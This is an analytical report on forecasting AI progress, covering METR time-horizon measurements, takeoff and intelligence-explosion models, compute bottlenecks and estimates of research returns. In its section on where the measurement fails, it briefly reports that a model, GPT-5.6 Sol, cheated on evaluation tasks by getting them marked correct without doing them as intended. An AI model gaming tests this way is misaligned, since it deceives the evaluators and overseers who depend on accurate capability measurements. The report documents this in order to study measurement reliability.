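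According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement begins with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as:

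Odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For example, a model with an 8-hour horizon and a β of 1 has even odds of success on an 8-hour task. On a 2-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance, so its 80 percent time horizon is 2 hours. On a 32-hour task its chance of success is 20 percent.

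METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success rates. Estimating a 99 percent horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 2-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take a person. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time. The AI's even chance of success is an average over 2-hour tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

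The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date of the data. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, new 228 tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
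| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of new results combines old and new estimates. The later rows suggest that progress has sped up, but they are based on fewer models. Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March it corrected another mistake in its calculations.

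The time horizon agrees fairly well with the capability scale behind the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that this formula explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

Time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5 it gives a time horizon of about 181 minutes, which is between METR's old result of 138 minutes and its new one of 214. With capability growing 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The agreement is useful evidence that both scales follow the same general improvement. It is weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade, because both scales rely largely on tasks with clear answers.

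### Where the measurement fails

METR can only locate a model's horizon if the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at harder ones. By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task set "nearly saturated", and METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

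The human completion times are also least reliable at this end of the scale. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

Cheating made the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. An AI cheats when it gets a task marked as correct without doing it in the intended way. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave the model a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several long tasks then had no data. METR (2026) considers none of these figures robust.

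The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If two forecasters started from these two figures and both assumed a doubling every 88.6 days, their predicted dates for the same time-horizon milestone would be more than a year apart.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024.

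The new tests also include tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore a limited guide to research taste, which depends on choosing good questions as well as solving them.

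Critics say that even a precise time horizon would be a poor guide to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR largely accepts that its tasks are unrealistic. They rarely penalize mistakes or require working with others, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, he puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert may work up to ten times as fast as the general programmers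 in METR's tests. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The projection from a separate index also adds its own error to the comparison. Naam's evidence is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of a job that a company could hand over to AI.

These problems matter most in models that depend heavily on the time horizon. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and Kwa doubts that anyone can define the horizon well enough to estimate it. His own model maps effective compute directly to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that each year S grows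 fivefold and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, or 1.11 orders of magnitude.

A model that leaves out the time horizon still requires judgement. Kwa estimates that raising the automated share from 50 to 73 percent takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He describes his parameters as basically educated guesses and suggests that repeated studies of how much AI helps real researchers could improve them.

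### Gan's index from 0 to 1

Gan's capability index runs from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts. It depends even more on judgement because it uses no test scores. Gan describes the intermediate levels as milestones too, but assumptions determine when a lab reaches them.

In the worked scenario, a full-speed lab's compute grows eightfold over the 18-month takeoff period. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this growth makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Combined with the tenfold speed-up from better AI, research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The lab therefore moves slowly along the index at first, reaching 0.5 after 15.1 months and covering the second half in about the last three months.

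Nobody can measure 0.5 directly, so a regulator would need a stand-in, such as an ECI score or a time horizon, and someone would have to decide which score corresponds to 0.5. Gan's general results avoid this problem because they hold for any continuous relationship between capability and research speed, but the dates and risk figures in the worked scenario depend on the one Gan chose.

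## How AI research speeds itself up in the equations

Software efficiency, S, has grown by a large factor every year. Models of automated research calculate its growth from the research that produces it, rather than by extending the past trend. AI now does part of this research, so better software leads to more research, which leads to better software.

### The law of motion for software

Most of these models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

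Growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and k is baseline productivity. λ (lambda) captures diminishing returns to effort. When λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) captures how much harder ideas become to find. When β is 0.4, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 24 percent if R stays the same. A fixed team that took 12 months to double S would then need almost 16 months to double it again. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers and buying more compute every year.

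Now suppose AI does all the research. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally skilled AI, so R doubles too. Putting S in place of R gives:

Growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| Values | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | 12 months | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
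| λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |

S grows 32-fold in about 52 months in the first row and 81 months in the second. If the first pattern never stopped, S would become infinite after about 15 years. Real software can't improve without limit, so the equation must fail before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, accounts for this limit by making returns worse as software approaches its maximum efficiency.

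Modellers often combine the two parameters into one ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to software research. It is the number of times S doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the table, r is 1.25 in the first row and 0.71 in the second.

Baseline productivity has no effect on this condition. If k were twice as large, the doublings in the second row would take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months, so progress would be faster but would still slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes between how fast progress is and whether the loop sustains itself. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that a loop is self-sustaining, and a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. The paper adds that if labs share improvements, the industry can pass the threshold even when no single lab does.

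### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 model covers the period when AI can do some research tasks and people still do the rest. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation. Their output determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next time step. Better AI therefore improves both chips and software, and a richer economy can spend more on each.

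The level of automation depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's median estimate is that training AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that training AI that can do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times less. The model interpolates between these two points.

Automating part of the research has a limited effect while people still do the rest. If AI takes over 20 percent of the work, researchers can spend all their time on the other 80 percent, and output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. METR uses this rule, called Amdahl's law, in Kwa's simpler model. Davidson guesses slightly higher speed-ups, of about 1.3 when AI does 20 percent of research tasks and 1.8 when it does 40 percent. In his simulations, the growing speed-up cuts the time it takes to go from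 20 to 100 percent of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it with 10,000 sets of parameter values. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that AI would go from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in under a year, and a 50 percent chance that it would do so in under three years. With a median training requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the chance of a transition in under a year rose to about 40 percent. The training requirement, which nobody can measure, therefore affects the speed of the transition as well as its date.

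### AI 2027's research speed multipliers

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a simpler calculation. It starts with a superhuman coder, an AI roughly as productive as 30 copies of a lab's best programmer for every coder the lab employs, with each copy working 30 times as fast. The later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. The forecast estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much the AI at each milestone would multiply the speed of research. A simulation raises this multiplier gradually between milestones.

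For example, suppose people would need four years to get from one milestone to the next. With a constant multiplier of 5, this takes 9.6 months. If the multiplier instead rises steadily from 5 to 25 along the way, it takes about 4.8 months.

There is little evidence for either of these inputs, since no lab can observe how long its staff would take to invent superintelligence unaided. The forecast included a value of r, but the team derived it crudely from its own estimate for the first gap. With the median settings, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

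The separate AI 2027 timelines model, which forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, mistakenly and implicitly assumed that growth in S never gets harder to achieve. Under that assumption, permanently doubling research speed would double the growth rate of S forever. With a positive β, the growth rate rises only temporarily. If r is 1.25 and research input otherwise grows steadily, permanently doubling that input eventually makes S about 2.4 times higher than it would otherwise have been, but S returns to its old growth rate.

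When the AI Futures Project built its new model, it fixed this mistake and lowered the estimated speed-up from early AI systems. Together, these two changes delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years. Adding experiment compute, which the old model had left out, delayed it by about another year. New parameter estimates and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for the rest of the five-year change between the median runs.

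### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model separates the amount of experimental work from the value of each experiment. In simplified form:

R = X × T

X is experiment throughput and T is research taste. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute:

X = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns by raising the raw amount of compute to the power 0.65 and the raw amount of labour to roughly the power 0.5. α sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ (rho) controls how easily one can replace the other. The project's median estimate of ρ is −0.155.

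The model calculates the coding labour for each task by multiplying the compute running AI coders by the AI's efficiency at that task, then adding human labour. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones AI does badly limit how much the others contribute.

If α is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, a hundredfold increase in coding labour from automation raises L tenfold but X only about 2.9-fold. Even unlimited coding labour could raise X at most about 88-fold, because the lab would still have the same compute for experiments.

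Research taste has no such ceiling in this formula. The model sets a median human researcher's taste at 1 and a 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7. On the assumed distribution, each standard deviation of skill makes a researcher's experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. The AI Futures Project applies the same scale to AI. It uses how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast AI taste improves.

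The model's simulations have three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder. The time horizon required for this milestone is a separate judgement. In the second, AI improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI can do all the research, and an intelligence explosion follows within months in some runs, while in others progress slows until the lab gets more compute.

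The fastest runs usually have what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which progress accelerates through better taste alone. The condition is easiest to see if coding labour and compute stay fixed, so that X is constant. Suppose taste rises in proportion to S^τ. Then:

Growth rate of S ∝ S^(τ − β)

Progress accelerates if τ (tau) is larger than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. For example, if AI taste improved by two standard deviations each time S rose tenfold, τ would be about 0.37, and progress would accelerate only if β were below 0.37.

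With Eli Lifland's median parameters, the condition fails, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last. The condition holds in 38 percent of his samples, and in 17 percent, progress accelerates at least as sharply as in the median AI 2027 forecast. The project attributes most of the difference between the two models to a lower estimate of how fast AI taste improves. This estimate is weakly grounded because it comes from measures of other skills.

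A run that fails the taste-only condition can still reach superintelligence quickly, because the full model also includes growing compute and further automation of coding. The full model gives a 43 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raises this to 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

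### The compute bottleneck

Critics of fast takeoff argue that researchers, human or AI, need compute to test their ideas. If a lab has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for ten large experiments, most of the researchers may add little. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. In the throughput formula, it equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), or about 0.87 at the median.

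Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress accelerates if AI can replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed. In the notation used here, with γ (gamma) as the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

| Elasticity | What it means | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Enough labour can make up for a lack of compute | λ > β |
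| Exactly 1 | Labour always helps, but only in part | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | Compute puts a ceiling on research | β < 0 |

In the earlier example of accelerating progress, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. If the elasticity is 1 and γ is 0.5, the left side falls to 0.25. Progress then slows, and each doubling of S takes about 11 percent longer than the last. When the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

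The AI Futures Model has an elasticity below 1 and still produces explosions, because it treats taste as a multiplier on throughput instead of an input to it. Whitfill and Wu count all thinking as labour, so the ceiling applies to taste too. Much of the dispute is about which treatment is right. Better judgement can make up for limited compute by replacing a large experiment with a small, well-designed one. But if some ideas can only be shown to work in large training runs, good taste can reduce the number of failures without removing the need for those runs.

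Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. At that value, when the price of labour doubles relative to compute, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee.

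The second version of the model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. A useful experiment takes more compute as the best models grow. This version gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

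The two versions give different results because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. Measured against the price of raw compute, this suggests that labs were replacing labour with compute, but measured against the price of experiments, it suggests that they had to keep buying experiments despite the rising price.

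The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a very different ratio. The assumption makes the second result especially doubtful, because it effectively fixes the number of frontier experiments each lab could run, and the regression also controls for training compute. An estimate near zero may therefore come partly from how they built the data.

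Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a possible bottleneck other than chips, which is that a lab can't split some research among ever more AI researchers, for example because an experiment depends on an earlier result. A mild limit of this kind would slow an explosion, and a strict one would prevent it. Epoch AI notes that AI could still speed up research if each copy became more intelligent.

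### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r from past growth. If S grows at a constant rate while research input also grows steadily, the law of motion requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of S. Therefore:

r = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R

If S and R both triple every year, r is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

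| Study | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. The studies cover different fields and measure efficiency in different ways. In all of them, labs were adding researchers and compute at the same time, so an r of 1.2 from those years can't show what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same.

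Davidson and Houlden's estimate doesn't directly contradict Whitfill and Wu's, because they measure different parameters. An r above 1 is enough for acceleration if labour can replace compute, but even an r of 3 isn't enough if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to specify how people, AI and compute combine. They ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research output, and whether this is enough to produce the next improvement of the same size. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

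Returns to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of S on AI capability

Software efficiency and research input are both estimated to roughly triple each year, which implies returns to research of 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where ten times as much compute adds about 15 points. One more point therefore requires roughly 15 percent more software efficiency and, with returns of 1, about 15 percent more research. The feedback loop sustains itself if an AI that is one point better makes research at least about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the test for Anthropic would be whether switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least that much more productive.

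The actual effect is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean about 2 to 4 percent per point.

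They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. An average over 16 points also understates the effect of the latest points if each point now helps more than the one before.

The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which S grows tenfold a year. Changing only this estimate would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. A consistent calculation would reverse part of this change, since a higher estimate for software goes with a lower one for compute. Research input may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

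Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and the gains would then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI may help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run faster. They also cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large training runs, so better algorithms might achieve much less if compute stopped growing.

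Progress below the threshold would not necessarily slow in practice, because the calculation holds staff and compute fixed, while real labs keep adding both. It also leaves out the economic loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, published six weeks after Cunningham and colleagues', divides the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. Capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks.

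To estimate capability growth, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and uses GATE's value for how easily one research task can replace another. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both need to be above 1, and they are in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the simulations draw from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

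Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and it is also harder to estimate. Estimates of its growth in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. They ask whether AI's current contribution to research is already large enough, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if the historical relationships continued. A feedback loop can be too weak today and still pass the threshold once AI does more of the work.

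Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute and any gain from AI with better taste than the best humans, except as higher efficiency. If experiments were essential and the compute for them stayed fixed, as in Whitfill and Wu's case with an elasticity below 1, research input would reach a limit and the 49 percent would fall to zero.

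## Milestones as thresholds and the dates they imply

Growth equations produce a path for effective compute or research speed. To get a date from that path, a modeller chooses a milestone, decides what value of the variable counts as reaching it, and solves for the time at which the path crosses that value. If growth is steady and everything is in orders of magnitude, the calculation is:

Time to crossing = (threshold − present value) ÷ growth rate

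Suppose a milestone needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run. At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 3.4 years. If the milestone really needs seven, the crossing comes 3 ÷ 1.18, or about 2.5 years, later. In general:

Error in date = error in threshold ÷ growth rate

The same mistake about the threshold shifts the implied date by 2.5 years whether the milestone is near or far away. An equal mistake about the present value shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction. A mistake about the growth rate matters more for distant milestones. Raising the rate from 1.18 to 1.48 orders of magnitude per year brings a milestone four orders of magnitude away forward by eight months, and one twelve orders away forward by two years.

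The rule explains how forecasters can be very unsure about compute requirements and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. The two training requirements that Epoch AI tried in Davidson's takeoff model, 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP, differ by a factor of 100,000, but at a growth rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year they would be reached only 4.2 years apart. Slower growth widens the range. If compute stopped growing and software efficiency tripled each year, an uncertainty of three orders of magnitude would spread the dates over more than six years.

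Uncertainty about the growth rate also gives forecasts a long tail of late dates. Growth of four orders of magnitude takes two years at 2 orders of magnitude per year, four years at 1 and eight years at 0.5. This is one reason a forecaster's most likely year can come before their median, as it did for the AI 2027 team. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

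### The time horizon required for an Automated Coder

An AI counts as an Automated Coder when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company might still keep every engineer, because people and AI together can do better than either alone. The superhuman coder in the older AI 2027 forecasts is a harder milestone, because it must far outpace the company's top programmers while using only 5 percent of the company's compute. Dates for the two milestones are therefore not directly comparable.

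The AI Futures Model originally estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from the METR time horizon such an AI would have. Kokotajlo put that horizon at three years of human work, then cut it to one year in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both figures are for the 80 percent time horizon, which is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon in METR's headline results. If the 50 percent horizon is four times as long, a reader who confuses the two gets a date two doublings too early, which is eight months at a four-month doubling time.

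Lowering the threshold from three work-years of 2,000 hours each to one removes log₂(3), or 1.58, doublings, which take about six months at four months each. The same update shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which probably mattered more. An AI with an 80 percent horizon of one hour needs 12.6 doublings to reach three work-years. These take 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 months at a four-month doubling time, or 19 months less. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The full model also lets doublings speed up, so its dates don't match this simple calculation.

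Kokotajlo made the cut because of his impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which is some evidence for it. If an AI with a horizon of hours already does much of an engineer's work, the whole job may require a shorter horizon than he had thought. But nobody has measured the horizon at which a company would give up its engineers, and another forecaster could use the same AI and leave the requirement at three years.

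### Benchmark tasks and an engineer's job

An AI could complete very long benchmark tasks and still be unable to replace a software team. Witkin points out, from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, that automatic scoring limits how open-ended the tasks can be and that few of them require the AI to use a scarce resource efficiently. Engineers at an AI company also have to decide what is worth building, share expensive chips and deal with the consequences when something breaks.

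An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. The same AI's horizons on these two kinds of task could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. That is more than five doublings, or nearly two years of progress if each doubling takes four months.

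Modellers allow for the gap between the benchmark and the job by setting the requirement high. Hardly any single coding task takes a person a year, so a one-year requirement is partly a safety margin for everything the benchmark leaves out. This works if the gap stays the same size. A constant threefold gap, for example, delays the Automated Coder by 1.58 doublings. If AI improves more slowly at real work than at the benchmark, the gap keeps growing and a fixed margin will eventually be too small.

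Redwood Research doesn't see the gap on companies' internal tasks growing rapidly. Naam says it is growing every month, citing OpenAI's horizon on real internal tasks, which rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and staff may give AI messier work as it improves. Still, this disagreement affects the date more than the choice between one year and three does, because it concerns the growth rate.

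### Accelerating horizons and titotal's critique

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. In some of its simulations the growth was superexponential, meaning each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. The usual argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. An AI also plausibly needs fewer new skills to go from one-year to two-year tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks.

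In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal attacked this part of the model at length. The objections are easier to follow with the formula. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, then:

Time for n doublings = D × (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes 5 months and q is 0.9, all the doublings together take no more than 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value.

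| Starting horizon | Doublings to one work-year | Steady 5-month doublings | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 65 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 19 | 94 months | 43 months |

Starting from a time horizon 60 times shorter delays the milestone by 29 months under steady doubling, but by only 6 months on the accelerating curve. titotal objected that such a forecast depends on how quickly the doublings shrink, which is a judgement, and barely on how capable AI is now. If each doubling is 5 percent shorter than the last instead of 10 percent, the first row's 37 months become 49. This small change in the assumption adds 12 months, about twice the delay from a sixtyfold change in the starting point on the same curve.

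titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly. Later data are kinder to it. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half as long as for all models since 2019, which is what acceleration would look like. However, a single jump to a faster steady rate around 2024 would look much the same, and a steady rate never leads to an infinite horizon.

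Lifland updated the model while titotal was writing the article, and he checked the article for errors before it came out. titotal thought the new version addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. In replies to critics, the forecasters said they expected faster growth than METR's long-run trend because the doubling time had already dropped to about four months in 2024 and 2025, it might keep shrinking, and AI would speed up research before it became a superhuman coder. They added that they had nearly finished the AI 2027 story before METR published its time-horizon results, so the story wasn't based on METR's curve.

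This answers the criticism that they had no reasons, but the date is still just as sensitive to the assumed shape. The old model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

The December 2025 redesign made the horizon depend on effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in compute now delays the milestone. The AI Futures Project kept the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets, which Kwa criticised for its large effect on the date. The redesign therefore fixed several errors but left titotal's main complaint largely unaddressed.

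The project's website originally used Lifland's parameters by default, and news articles confused the public by reporting the new model's later dates as a change in the team's views. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their own medians had shifted gradually. The website now uses Kokotajlo's parameters by default.

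### Coding uplift and revenue as other anchors

By August 2026 the team was looking to replace the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend should accelerate.

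They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the extra part, uplift minus 1. In the simplest version of their method:

Time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

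| Present uplift | Required uplift | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 20 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 |

The required uplift of 32 comes from the full model's median run, and it adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the threshold matters much less than it did with the time horizon, and less than uncertainty about the current uplift. An uplift of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's results, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Switching between these two estimates moves the date by more than two and a half years.

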